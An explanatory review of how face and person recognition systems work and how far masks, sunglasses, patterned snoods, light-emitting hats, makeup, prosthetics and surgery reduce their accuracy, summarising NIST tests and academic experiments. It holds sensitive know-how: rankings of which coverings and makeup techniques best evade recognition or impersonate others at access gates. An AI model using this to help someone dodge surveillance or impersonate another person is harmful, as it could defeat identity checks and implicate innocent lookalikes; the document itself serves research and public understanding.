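# How well computer vision recognises people and objects that deliberately change their appearance

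## How do recognition systems work, and what can a person change?

Computer vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from images and video, such as whether a picture contains a person, who that person is, or what kind of vehicle is on the road. Its best-known use is face recognition. Work on face recognition began in the mid-1960s, when Woodrow Bledsoe and colleagues had people mark points on photographs by hand and used a computer to compare 20 distances between them, such as the width of the mouth. Bledsoe reported difficulties with head rotation, lighting, expression and ageing. Developers have since overcome most of these problems. The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) reports that the leading algorithms of 2023 return the correct entry in 99.9% of searches through 12 million police mugshots, and that the few failures come from facial injury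 and long-term ageing.

Mugshots, however, are standardised photographs of people facing the camera. Someone who wants to avoid recognition can choose whatever change most reduces the system's accuracy, and the photographs that trained the system may contain nothing like it. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on testing at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) said a face search should always succeed given a recent leading algorithm, a matching photograph on file that is not too old, an unmanipulated image, and only limited problems of image quality. The caveats include covered faces and attacks.

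### Four kinds of change and two aims

Deliberate changes of appearance fall into four kinds, which work in different ways.

- **Covering** hides part of the face or body behind a mask, sunglasses, a hat or a scarf. It mostly takes information away.
- **Cosmetic or structural alteration** covers makeup, false noses, beards and full silicone masks. The camera still records a complete face, but some of its colours or contours are false.
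- **Change of clothes** leaves the face alone and replaces most of what a distant camera records of a person.
- **Optimised patterns** are patterns that somebody has computed to cause errors in a recognition model and then edited into an image, printed on fabric or painted on a surface. A pattern that a person draws by eye, or a random one, does not count.

The kinds overlap. A cloth mask with a computed print is both a covering and an optimised pattern, so measuring the print's effect also requires testing a plain mask of the same shape.

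Evasion means changing your appearance so that the system does not detect you, or does not match you to your own record. Impersonation means changing it so that the system matches you to a particular other person. According to Grother, an evader tries to minimise the similarity score that a system computes for two faces, while an impersonator tries to maximise it. Impersonation is usually harder because an impersonator has to end up close to one stored record, whereas an evader can end up anywhere far enough from one.

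Terms vary considerably between papers. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) call evasion "obfuscation" in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*. Many others call it "dodging", but Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, use that word only when a person wants the system to mistake them for somebody else, no matter whom.

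### From photograph to decision

A face recognition system discards nearly everything the camera recorded. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), a critique of the technology, describes how a system processes a typical surveillance image of about 2 million pixel values. The software locates 5 points on the face, cuts out a square of 12,544 pixels, turns that square into 512 numbers, and ends with a single score. A disguise can interfere at each of these steps.

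**Detection.** A detector scans the image and draws a box around each face it finds. If it misses a face, the later steps, including comparison, don't run for that face, and the person evades recognition. Petrelli and colleagues note that poor light, partial obstruction and unusual expressions can all cause this. Coverings are therefore the obvious threat at this step, though makeup or a pattern that breaks up the layout of a face could also prevent detection. A missed detection goes unnoticed in a crowd, but a passport gate stays shut if it detects no face.

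**Alignment.** The software then finds landmarks, commonly the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It rotates, scales and shifts the picture until these points sit at fixed positions, then crops the rest away. This removes most of the clothing and background, so a new coat does little against face recognition. Kilany and Mahfouz cite a test in which alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a face recognition network, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removes about two thirds of the errors. A disguise can also disrupt alignment. When a mask hides the nose and mouth, the software has to estimate where they are, and a wrong estimate skews the face used in the next step. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, measured a small version of this effect. Altered photographs shifted the estimated landmarks by about 2.6 pixels, and the misalignment alone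 added between 1.8 and 4.4 percentage points to the rate of successful evasion.

**Embedding.** A neural network turns the cropped face into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. Developers train the network on labelled photographs of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people, adjusting its internal weights until photographs of the same person produce similar lists and photographs of different people do not. Makeup, prosthetics, partial coverings and optimised patterns all affect this step. Very fine changes probably do not, because the input image is small, often 112 by 112 pixels, and the National Academies note that hair and skin pores are not visible at that size. No single number in the list represents a feature such as the width of the nose or the distance between the eyes, so nobody can tell from the list which part of a face produced a match. To find out, researchers have to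 cover or alter parts of the face and measure the effect.

**Comparison.** The system compares the new embedding, x, with a stored one, y. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows in a space of 512 dimensions:

S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

A score of 1 means that the arrows point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. If the score exceeds a decision threshold, which the system's owner chooses, the system classifies the two images as showing the same person. *City Sentinel* (2026), which describes a surveillance system for live camera feeds, sets the threshold at 0.35.

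Some systems add presentation attack detection, software that judges whether a face shown to the camera has been disguised or faked. It works alongside these steps, so a disguise that defeats the matching can still raise an alarm.

### What a threshold does to a disguise

Suppose that a person's stored photograph and a new, undisguised one have a cosine similarity of 0.70, and that a disguise lowers the score to 0.38. The disguise has moved the new embedding from about 46 to about 68 degrees away from the stored one. Despite this large change, a system with a threshold of 0.35 still declares a match, while one with a threshold of 0.45 does not. With the same disguise, camera and network, whether the person evades recognition depends on the threshold, which they probably do not know.

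A lower threshold would catch more disguised people, but it would also match more strangers. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that the system wrongly rejects, and the false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that it wrongly accepts. Raising the threshold increases the false non-match rate, which helps people who are trying to avoid recognition, and reduces the false match rate, which makes it harder to impersonate someone else.

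Testers therefore fix one error rate and report the other. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) describes NIST's tests on border photographs. With the false match rate fixed at 1 in 100,000, the most accurate algorithms wrongly rejected about 0.3% of unmasked travellers. A result for a disguise means little without a baseline like this for undisguised faces.

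Raw scores mean even less, since every developer uses a different scale. Grother's talk includes a comparison of two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, in which he looks very different. An algorithm from 2024 gave the pair a score of 6803.72, and one from 2025 gave it 0.4118. Both are strong matches, because fewer than 5 in 10 million comparisons of different people would score as high. An algorithm from 2014 failed to match the photographs, giving them 2521, a score that nearly half of all pairs of different people would reach. Since the newer algorithms matched photographs that the 2014 one could not, old results on disguises may be a poor guide to current systems.

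The thresholds also differ between networks that all use cosine similarity. Parlayıcı and colleagues set four common research networks to a false match rate of 1% and got thresholds of 0.179, 0.271, 0.288 and 0.467. A score of 0.38 would pass on three and fail on the fourth, though the same pair of photographs would not get the same score from each network.

The choice of threshold affects the figure that studies of attacks mostly report, the attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which an altered appearance causes the intended error. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that ten of the thirteen published methods they examined used the same four thresholds, which date from 2021. On the uncropped photographs that many of these studies used, those thresholds accepted 2.3% to 5.4% of pairs of different people as matches instead of 1%, which helps an impersonator. When the researchers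 reran two published impersonation methods with corrected thresholds, the success rates fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%.

### One comparison or ten thousand

Face recognition covers two tasks. Verification is a one-to-one comparison, in which a phone or passport gate checks whether the person in front of it is the person on record. Identification is a one-to-many comparison, in which the system compares a new image, called the probe, with a gallery of stored people to find out who it shows. Someone attacking a verification system has reason to impersonate the person on record, because a match gives access, while someone facing an identification system has reason to evade a match, because being recognised could get them into trouble. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) notes that definitions of the term differ, and that companies sometimes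 market as facial recognition tools that estimate traits such as age or sex and do not match identities.

A gallery gives the system many opportunities to make a false match. Daugman, of the University of Cambridge, derives the effect from the chance of getting through every comparison without one. Take a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 100,000 and a gallery of 10,000 people, none of whom is the person in the probe. The chance that a single comparison goes right is 0.99999, and the chance that all 10,000 go right is 0.99999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, or about 0.905. That leaves a chance of about 9.5% that the system matches the person to somebody. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the general formula for a gallery of N people:

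chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

To bring the 9.5% down to 1%, the owner needs a false match rate of about 1 in a million. With a gallery of 12 million people, the same target requires a rate below 1 in a billion. Larger galleries therefore need stricter thresholds, and a stricter threshold lets the disguised person at 0.38 go unrecognised.

The formula fits at least one field test fairly well. Petrelli and colleagues cite a 2022 British police trial with estimated false-positive rates of 0.002% for a watchlist of 1,000 people and 0.017% for one of 10,000, so a list ten times as long produced about eight and a half times as many false alarms. But the formula wrongly treats comparisons as independent and equally likely to produce a false match. Relatives resemble one another, and current algorithms cannot tell identical twins apart. NIST notes that a significant minority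 of search algorithms do not work through the gallery one comparison at a time, and some keep the rate of false matches constant however large the gallery gets.

The best score among strangers rises only slowly as more people enrol, according to the National Academies, so the owner of even a large gallery needs to raise the threshold only slightly. Whether that increase matters for a disguise depends on how close the disguise has already brought the score to the threshold.

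Police investigations often don't use a threshold. The system returns the most similar candidates, perhaps 50, and a person looks through the list. To keep someone off that list, a disguise has to lower their score so far that 50 strangers score higher. In one NIST test with a heavily blurred photograph and a gallery of 12 million, two algorithms still ranked the right person 16th and 42nd, so an investigator could have found the match. A larger gallery helps the evader somewhat in this kind of search, because it contains more lookalikes. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites measurements on galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people in which accuracy at the top of the list fell by roughly the same amount each time the gallery doubled.

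Researchers typically score such ranked lists with two measures, and *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports both. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the top result is the right person. Mean average precision (mAP) accounts for every correct image in the gallery. If the gallery holds two photographs of the person and they appear at ranks 1 and 4, then 100% of the results are correct down to the first photograph and 50% down to the second, so the search scores the average, 75%. The mAP is the mean of these scores over all searches. A system can have a high rank-1 accuracy and a poor mAP when it finds the easy photograph of a person but misses the ones in which they look different.

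### Systems that do not need a face

Other recognition systems work on the whole body or on objects, and a change that defeats one of them may leave another untouched.

Person detection finds human figures in an image and gives each a box and a confidence score, but does not identify them. To evade it, a person has to lower their score below the system's cut-off so that the software does not detect them. A face mask is unlikely to do this because the rest of the body remains visible. Patterned clothing is a more plausible method.

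Person re-identification looks for the same person in images from other cameras or other times. Like face identification, it computes an embedding for each image and ranks a gallery, but the input is usually a crop of the whole body, often too coarse to show the face well. Clothing is an excellent way to tell people apart within a single afternoon. A network that relies on it will fail when the person changes clothes, unless it has also learned more lasting features, such as body shape or gait.

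Object classification assigns an image to one of a fixed set of categories, such as car, dog or traffic sign. It normally has no gallery of stored individuals. The network scores each category and chooses the one with the highest score. Evasion here means causing any wrong answer, and the counterpart of impersonation is causing a particular wrong answer.

### What the designer of a pattern knows

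Anyone can put on a scarf without knowing how the system works, but an optimised pattern requires a model to optimise it on. How well the pattern works depends heavily on which model is used.

In a white-box attack, the designer can see the target model's structure and weights, and can calculate how changing any pixel would affect the score. In a black-box attack, the designer lacks that access, so they usually optimise the pattern on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. This is called transfer when it succeeds. Kilany and Mahfouz consider white-box access unrealistic because companies rarely publish their weights. White-box results are therefore something like an upper limit, and transfer is a better guide to what could happen on a street. However, a designer could come close to white-box access if the target is built on a freely available network.

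The other large difference is between a digital test, in which the experimenter edits the change into an image file, and a physical test, in which somebody wears or paints it and a camera photographs the result. Digital tests are easy to run and repeat, but they leave out the effects of folds in the cloth, changing light, distance and printing. They can also skip part of the recognition system. Of the thirteen methods that Parlayıcı and colleagues examined, only one aligned the faces before testing. When they passed the altered images from a standard attack through proper detection, alignment and cropping, still without printing or photographing anything, the attack's success rate fell from 54.8% to 24.4%.

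### Convolution, attention and inductive bias

Most of the networks in these experiments are convolutional networks (CNNs). A convolution applies a small filter, such as a three-by-three grid of weights, to a patch of the image. It multiplies each of the nine pixels by the matching weight and adds up the results, then moves one pixel along and repeats this with the same weights until it has covered the image. If the weights are negative on the left, zero in the middle and positive on the right, the sum is large where the image changes from dark to light from left to right, so this filter maps vertical edges. Training sets the weights. The resulting maps pass through a simple non-linear function and then to another layer of filters. Successive layers can combine edges into textures, and textures into larger parts. Early layers combine only neighbouring pixels, so only later layers can capture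 the overall arrangement of a face or body.

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a marker for its position. In every layer, it computes how much weight each patch should give to every other patch, then mixes in their contents in those proportions. This operation, called attention, lets the network relate the chin to the forehead in the first layer. Attention could hinder or help a disguise, and the design alone does not determine which. The network might give a covered region little weight and rely on the rest of the face, or a printed pattern might influence how it processes everything else in the image.

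The two designs differ in their inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that a system has before it sees any data. Every system needs one, because many different rules can fit the same training images. If every taxi in the training set is yellow and has a sign on the roof, "yellow car" and "car with a sign on the roof" fit equally well. Whether the network still recognises a repainted taxi depends on which rule it learned. A CNN has a built-in preference for local patterns that mean the same thing wherever they occur in an image. A vision transformer has fewer such preferences, so it has to learn more from its training data and generally needs more of it.

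Designers can also build in much stronger assumptions, such as fixed filters, a three-dimensional model of the face or a skeleton for the body. Older face recognition systems did a lot of this, and Bledsoe's 20 distances were an extreme case. A system that measures only the spacing of facial landmarks is unaffected by the colour of someone's lipstick, but has very little left to measure once a mask covers the mouth. Suppliers largely dropped their hand-made features in the decade after 2014, when researchers at Facebook trained a CNN on 800 to 1,200 photographs of each of 4,030 people and greatly improved on the accuracy of the time.

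## How much do masks, glasses and hats reduce face recognition?

A disguise can have almost no effect on a face recognition system or defeat it completely, depending on which part of the face it covers. Gibson and Smith measured this in *The Emperor’s New Masks* (2015), using photographs of 325 people, each in the same 28 disguises, some of them single items and some combinations. A commercial system that had done well in NIST's 2013 tests compared each disguised face with six undisguised photographs of the same person, at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. Comparisons in which the system detected no face counted as failures.

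| Disguise | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Baseball hat, false moustache or covered eyebrows, each alone | over 99% |
| Glasses with clear lenses | 91–97% |
| Surgical mask pulled down below the nose | 95% |
| One eye covered | 89–95% |
| Surgical mask over nose, mouth and chin | 74% |
| Dark sunglasses | 55–65% |
| Domino mask (covers the area around the eyes, but not the eyes) | 53% |
| Surgical mask and covered eyebrows | 32% |
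| Dark sunglasses and hat | 31% |
| Dark sunglasses and moustache | 28% |
| Surgical mask and hat | 20% |
| Dark sunglasses and surgical mask | under 2% |

Combinations reduce recognition far more than the separate effects of each item would suggest. The hat alone lowered the match rate by less than 1%, so if a hat and a mask acted independently, the system should still have matched about 73% of people wearing both, but it matched only 20%. A likely reason is that a face contains more information than a system needs. Hiding the forehead makes little difference while the nose and mouth are visible, but it matters more when a mask covers them.

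Many of the failures happened before any comparison, because the system didn't detect a face. It detected one in only 70.6% of all the photographs, and in 1.2% of those with sunglasses and a mask. The system dates from when suppliers were just starting to adopt CNNs, so its percentages are a poor guide to current products, and the order of the disguises is more useful.

That order differed between Black and white participants. The system matched about 80% of white participants wearing the full surgical mask, but only 42% of Black men and 24% of Black women. With a domino mask and moustache, it matched 1% of white women and 12% of white men, but 64% of Black women and 60% of Black men. Gibson and Smith suspect that a covering reduces recognition more when it contrasts strongly with the surrounding skin. The sample included 21 Black women and 10 Black men, so the exact percentages are uncertain,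 but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

Everybody in the experiment wore the same items, so it shows what each item does but not how people disguise themselves when they can choose. The 2018 Disguised Faces in the Wild benchmark covers that case with internet photographs of 1,000 people, many of them in disguise, and of others who resemble or imitate them. These photographs are more realistic, but they mix coverings with beards, wigs and makeup, which makes it hard to trace a failure to one cause.

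### The mask tests of 2020

In July 2020 NIST published results for 89 commercial face recognition algorithms written before the COVID-19 pandemic. Its researchers used software to draw nine variants of mask on about 6 million photographs from earlier tests, then compared each masked face with an unmasked photograph of the same person. The false non-match rate of the most accurate algorithms rose from about 0.3% to about 5%, and many otherwise competent algorithms failed 20% to 50% of the time. Algorithms also failed more often to extract usable features from masked faces.

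In November, Ngan and colleagues added 65 newer algorithms, for a total of 152. The best error rates were now between 2.4% and 5%, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces*. The best algorithms had improved much less than a comparison with the earlier "5% to 50%" suggests. They still failed about 5% of the time with the mask that covered most of the face, and a few algorithms from before the pandemic remained among the most accurate.

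Most of the progress came from developers who had been far behind. In slides by NIST (2020), one pre-pandemic algorithm failed on 1% of unmasked faces and 43% of masked ones, and one developer cut its failure rate on masked faces from 43% to 5% by July 2020. The median false non-match rate on masked faces fell by only about 25%. Some of the new algorithms that wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of unmasked travellers still rejected 10% to 40% of masked ones.

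Because software drew the masks, Ngan and colleagues could vary one property at a time.

- **Nose coverage** had the largest effect. For the median newer algorithm, a mask worn below the nose multiplied the false non-match rate by about 6, one in the usual position by 20, and one reaching almost to the eyes by 30. The highest mask hid around 70% of the face.
- **Shape** mattered less. Wide masks that stretched across the cheeks produced about 1.5 times as many false non-matches as rounder ones.
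- **Colour** made a difference for many algorithms, which failed more often with black and red masks than with white and light blue ones. The researchers do not know why.

A mask is much more useful for avoiding recognition than for impersonating someone. The false match rate usually fell slightly when only the new photograph was masked, but when both photographs were masked, it was 10 to 100 times higher for most algorithms at the same threshold. A system set to accept 1 stranger in 100,000 would then accept between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Two masked strangers have a large area that looks the same, and less of each face is visible to tell them apart. Someone who enrols in a phone or office system while wearing a mask is therefore easier for another masked person to impersonate.

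The tests left out some difficulties that real masks and evaders can create. The travellers were cooperating and mostly looked at the camera, whereas an evader can look away. Every mask had a single flat colour, and Ngan and colleagues note that a pattern might make it harder for software to locate the face. A real dark mask can also make a camera brighten the whole picture and overexpose the skin around the eyes, an effect the tests missed because the masks were drawn on afterwards. Trying again after a rejection, as people at a gate normally can, may not help someone wearing a mask, because the same algorithm is likely to fail on the same covering.

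### Newer results

NIST has published little on masks since its November 2020 report, which is still the latest listed in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, a NIST overview updated in March 2025. Testing continued, and *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a page by Neurotechnology, a company that took part, lists 263 submitted algorithms and places the company's own third on masked faces. A ranking does not show how far error rates have fallen, but they probably have, because the best masked results of 2020 were about as good as the best unmasked results of mid-2017, and unmasked error rates dropped considerably in those three years. However, a mask over 70% of the face removes information that no algorithm can recover, so masked accuracy may not improve as much.

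*OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 openly available networks and three commercial services on altered versions of a standard set of 6,000 pairs of photographs. It used image-editing models to change people's age, expression and head angle, and to add makeup or a fringe and glasses. The 19 networks judged between 98.2% and 99.8% of the unaltered pairs correctly, compared with between 93.2% and 99.3% of the pairs with an added fringe and glasses.

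The networks that did best on ordinary photographs also tended to do best on altered faces. With the fringe and glasses, errors roughly quadrupled both for AdaFace, the most accurate network on unaltered pairs (from 0.17% to 0.69%), and for SphereFace, the least accurate (from 1.80% to 6.85%). Kang and colleagues found no such relationship for image faults such as noise and blur. Their explanation is that training photographs already show people with different glasses, hairstyles and expressions, so a network that learns to identify people well also learns to disregard these. If that is right, a better general-purpose network is a good defence against ordinary accessories. It is less clear whether it would also help against a covering chosen because it is unlike anything in the training set.

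These percentages look much better than NIST's partly because the test is easier. Accuracy here is the share of all pairs judged correctly, including pairs of different people, while NIST reports the share of travellers wrongly rejected at a threshold that admits only 1 stranger in 100,000. Kang and colleagues also aligned the photographs before altering them, so the 19 networks did not have to detect a covered face.

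Commercial services from Aliyun, iFLYTEK and Tencent did badly when random blobs covered 5% to 25% of the image. They rejected between 30% and 40% of these images. They were right on 87% to 99% of the images they accepted, but counting rejections as failures lowers all three to about 60%. The open networks scored 86% to 98% on the same kind of covering. Much of the gap probably arises because the services had to detect the face first, though a company may also set its service to reject uncertain matches instead of returning a best guess. In a crowd, a rejected image lets someone who is evading recognition go unidentified.

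### Disguises on people walking towards a camera

Few researchers have tested real coverings on moving people. Petrelli and colleagues did, starting with a two-hour workshop in which six product designers, who had not been told what the technology could do, produced 120 ideas for avoiding recognition. The researchers reduced these to 50 and tried mock-ups on themselves in spring 2021, using DeepFace, a free software package that offers a choice of recognition networks. Nineteen of the ideas defeated every set-up they tried.

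Three of the seven disguises were snoods, tubes of thin fabric pulled up over the face, with a pattern of blobs, lines or crosses. The others were a pair of safety goggles, glasses that shine light at the camera, a "halo" hat that lights the face from the brim, and a "rainbow" hat that projects changing coloured lights onto it. The goggles were a late addition, after a researcher found that a phone would not unlock for someone wearing a dusty pair.

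In a first trial, 14 white participants walked through a hall, a corridor and an access gate. At the gate, where the camera faced them directly, both networks tested identified everyone who wore no disguise. In the hall, where the camera was high in a corner, the better network identified more than 70% of people only when they wore no disguise or wore the halo hat with its light off. Bad angles and lighting therefore caused some of the failures in the hall. The researchers ran the main experiment at the gate because conditions there were best for recognition.

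That experiment had 39 participants, whom the researchers grouped as white (22), brown (9, all from India) and Black (8, all from Nigeria). Each walked towards the camera in 11 conditions: no disguise, the four passive disguises, and the three light-emitting ones both on and off. This produced 429 videos. The gallery held one good portrait of each participant. The software named each detected face in the sampled frames, and the most frequent name counted as its answer. In 2023, the researchers ran every video through 54 combinations of six recognition networks, three face detectors and three ways of measuring distance between embeddings. In January 2024, they repeated the test with three newer networks, QMagFace, ElasticFace and GhostFaceNet.

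The table gives the accuracy of the best configuration for each disguise, in 2023 and then in 2024.

| Disguise | White | Brown | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.89 → 1.00 | 0.88 → 1.00 |
| Glasses, lit | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.89 → 1.00 | 0.62 → 0.88 |
| Halo hat, lit | 0.55 → 0.45 | 0.78 → 1.00 | 0.75 → 0.88 |
| Snood with crosses | 0.48 → 0.95 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.50 → 1.00 |
| Goggles | 0.40 → 0.68 | 0.44 → 0.89 | 0.43 → 0.38 |
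| Snood with blobs | 0.33 → 0.90 | 0.33 → 0.89 | 0.25 → 0.50 |
| Snood with lines | 0.18 → 0.76 | 0.33 → 1.00 | 0.25 → 0.62 |

The snoods lost most of their effect within a year. QMagFace, which produced most of the best results in 2024, estimates the quality of each face image and uses that estimate when comparing faces. The researchers think this is why it works on partly visible faces. The lit halo hat, whose light washes out the nose and outline of a pale face, became slightly more effective on white participants, but the change was only two people out of 22. Petrelli and colleagues write that the lit hats made Black participants easier to recognise. Their 2023 figures support this for the rainbow hat (0.62 with the lights off, 0.75 with them on) but not for the halo hat (0.88 off, 0.75 on). There were only eight Black participants, so each difference is equivalent to one person.

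The 2023 baseline of 0.33 for white participants in the blob snood is also odd. The best configuration for this group detected only 6 faces across all their videos, and at most 2 of those detections can have been correct. It cannot have identified a third of 22 people, so the 0.33 probably leaves out videos in which the software detected nobody. If so, the blob snood worked better in 2023 than the table suggests.

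A larger problem is that the best configuration differs from row to row, and a camera operator can't pick a new network for each disguise. The statistical analysis avoids this by using one strong configuration from each year. It estimates how each disguise changes the odds of a correct identification (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) compared with a bare face. The lined snood cut the odds to about 5% of their bare-face level with the older network, FaceNet-512, but only to 24% with QMagFace. Goggles cut them to 24% with FaceNet-512 and 25% with QMagFace, so there was hardly any improvement. The lit halo hat reduced the odds more with the newer network, to 30% compared with 42% for FaceNet-512.

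The small gallery flatters the software even more. When Petrelli and colleagues added 3,000 strangers to the 39 portraits and ran a single QMagFace configuration, its accuracy on white participants without a disguise only slipped from 1.00 to 0.95. With disguises, it collapsed:

| Disguise (white participants) | 39 people in gallery | 3,000 strangers added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Snood with crosses | 0.95 | 0.68 |
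| Snood with blobs | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Snood with lines | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Goggles | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Halo hat, lit | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The lined snood's score in the 2024 results falls from 0.76 to 0.62 with a fixed configuration and to 0.20 with a larger gallery, about what the best 2023 configuration scored with only 39 people to choose from. The larger gallery adds 3,000 strangers, while police databases hold millions of people. The extra strangers hardly affect recognition of a bare face, because the right person scores far above all of them, but a snood lowers the right person's score to the level of the closest lookalikes.

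The other groups' results were less consistent. For brown participants, accuracy barely changed in the lined snood (0.78 to 0.75) but fell from 0.67 to 0.11 in goggles. Adding four video frames of each participant to the gallery reduced accuracy on undisguised faces by about 20%, possibly because the extra images made different people's records more similar.

When the software failed to identify someone, it often named another person instead. In the 2023 tests, it mistook undisguised white participants for one bearded Indian man 55 times, and disguised ones about 950 times. There were ten disguised walks for every undisguised one, so the rate per walk less than doubled. In a police search, an error like this could make an innocent person a suspect because a stranger wore a disguise.

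Petrelli and colleagues used no commercial software, because they had promised participants that the videos would stay under their control. They also weakened the light-emitting disguises to make them comfortable and safe to wear, and think the original versions would have worked better. A police force might therefore buy better software than the experiment used, and a determined person might wear a stronger disguise.

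### Which parts of the face carry identity

The region from the eyebrows to the bridge of the nose seems to matter most. When Petrelli and colleagues tested their mock-ups, every one that evaded recognition hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose, while masks and false features that left this area visible failed. They concluded that the mouth and chin were not critical, but NIST found that even a mask worn below the nose multiplied the median error rate by 6. The mouth and chin carry some identity information, but a system can usually recognise a face without it if the rest is clearly visible.

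Among Gibson and Smith's disguises, glasses with clear lenses reduced correct matches by only 3 to 9 percentage points, so most of the effect of sunglasses comes from the dark lenses rather than the frames. The domino mask, which leaves the eyes visible, did slightly more harm than dark sunglasses, so the brows, the skin around the eyes and the upper nose must matter too. How much a feature helps recognition also depends on what else is visible. Covering both eyebrows made almost no difference on an otherwise bare face, but among people in surgical masks it cut correct matches from 74% to 32%.

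Hiding the eyes can also disrupt face detection and alignment, so some of this reduction may be unrelated to identity. Gibson and Smith's percentages include detection and alignment failures.

Training can change which parts of the face a network relies on. If nearly all of the training photographs show whole faces, the network learns to use the shape of the mouth as a clue. A mask then hides the mouth and puts in its place a patch that the network has not learned to ignore. Developers can draw masks on some of the training photographs and keep the names attached to them. The lower face no longer helps to match those photographs with others of the same person, so training makes the network rely less on it and more on the eyes, brows and forehead.

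Developers can also program the shift explicitly. Ngan and colleagues describe a possible design in which software first checks for a mask. It computes one embedding from the whole face and another from the region around the eyes, and compares only the eye regions if either photograph shows a mask. This should prevent two masks from making strangers look alike. Two of the algorithms they tested, from the companies Idemia and Pensees, kept nearly the same false match rate whether neither, one or both faces were masked, though NIST had no information on how they worked.

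The evidence that training on masked faces caused the 2020 gains is also indirect, because developers did not have to tell NIST what they had changed. But general progress is unlikely to explain a fall from 43% to 5% in a few months.

Relying more on the eyes should make a system more vulnerable to anything that covers them. Results for goggles barely improved between FaceNet-512 and QMagFace, while snoods lost much of their effect. This is consistent with the eye region remaining a weak point, although Petrelli and colleagues do not report that either network was trained on masked faces. A direct test would measure how well algorithms adapted to masks recognise people wearing sunglasses. Ngan and colleagues left glasses and other eye coverings out of their experiments.

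## Can makeup and prosthetics hide or imitate an identity?

Makeup changes how a face looks without covering it. Foundation makes skin look smoother. Eyeliner, lipstick and eyebrow pencil change the contrast between the features and the surrounding skin. Darker and lighter shading imitates the shadows of a narrower nose or sharper cheekbones. The underlying bone doesn't change, and the distances between the eyes, nose and mouth stay almost the same.

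Makeup should therefore do little against a system like Bledsoe's. It could do more against a modern network, which receives a small, flat picture. Shading is one of the main clues to depth in such a picture, and the network may treat a painted shadow like a real one.

Prosthetics change the shape of the face. Latex or silicone pieces add volume to the nose, chin or brow, and unlike painted shading, they still look right when the head turns or the light moves. A full silicone mask replaces nearly everything the camera can see except the eyes. But both can only add material, so they cannot make a wide jaw narrow.

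Surgery can permanently change the shape of a face. In *Plastic Surgery*, Rathgeb, Dogan and colleagues (2020) expected operations on the eyelids and eyebrows to have a light or moderate effect on facial geometry, and operations on the nose and facial bones to have a larger one. In a 2010 test of six older recognition methods, the best had a rank-1 accuracy of 54% after surgery, compared with 84% on unaltered faces. Rathgeb and colleagues ran two newer systems on the same collection, and both ArcFace, a widely used open network, and FaceVACS, a commercial product, scored over 99%. On a new set of passport-style photographs of 638 patients, they scored 99.8% and 100%, no worse than on people who had not had surgery.

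These patients presumably wanted to look better, not to become unrecognisable. Rank-1 accuracy is also a lenient measure, because the right person can rank first with a score below the decision threshold. *Disguised Faces in the Wild 2019* (2019), the successor to *Disguised Faces in the Wild*, has 3,840 photographs of 600 people, including examples of bridal makeup and surgery. According to *On the Robustness of Face Recognition Algorithms Against Attacks and Bias* (2020), deep networks matched only about 50% of the dataset's surgery pairs at a false match rate of 0.01%. Less controlled photographs probably explain part of the gap, so it's hard to say how much surgery contributes.

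### Makeup by skilled artists

Until 2021, researchers mostly considered makeup a weak tool for impersonation. It had succeeded in about 8% and 20% of attempts on two earlier datasets, with the recognition system set to a false match rate of 0.1%. Drozdowski, Grobarek and colleagues (2021), in *Makeup Presentation Attack Potential Revisited*, suspected these rates were low because the makeup was mediocre. They searched the internet for artists who use makeup to look like other people, and collected 54 impersonations, each with a photograph of the target. To measure evasion, they compared 88 photographs of made-up artists with photographs of the same artists without makeup. They also collected 366 photographs of models in ordinary makeup.

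The table gives the results for ArcFace first and an unnamed commercial system second.

| False match rate | Successful impersonation | Successful evasion | Ordinary makeup wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90%, 89% | 41%, 71% | 0.5%, 0% |
| 0.1% | 69%, 69% | 67%, 77% | 0.5%, 1.1% |
| 0.01% | 37%, 54% | 88%, 90% | 1.1%, 2.2% |
| 0.001% | 10%, 20% | 96%, 98% | 7.1%, 7.5% |

At the 0.1% level that the EU's border agency recommends for several uses, the two systems the artists defeated matched every pair of photographs of people without makeup.

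The 69% describes what very good makeup can achieve, not how often a makeup disguise works. Artists post their successes, and Drozdowski and colleagues looked for skilled artists and kept only sharp, frontal images from high-definition sources. An artist may also copy the target's expression or lighting for the photograph, which someone at a passport gate can't do. The sample is also small. The 69% on ArcFace is 35 of 51 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of about 55% to 80%. The dataset lists only seven bare-faced photographs to go with the 54 impersonations, which suggests that very few artists produced the impersonations.

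Natural resemblance does not seem to explain the result. Before the makeup, the artists' scores against their targets were like those of any two strangers, and some artists succeeded with a target of the other sex or a very different age. Earlier work had found that a similar age, sex and face shape helped, but perhaps resemblance matters less when the artist is skilled enough.

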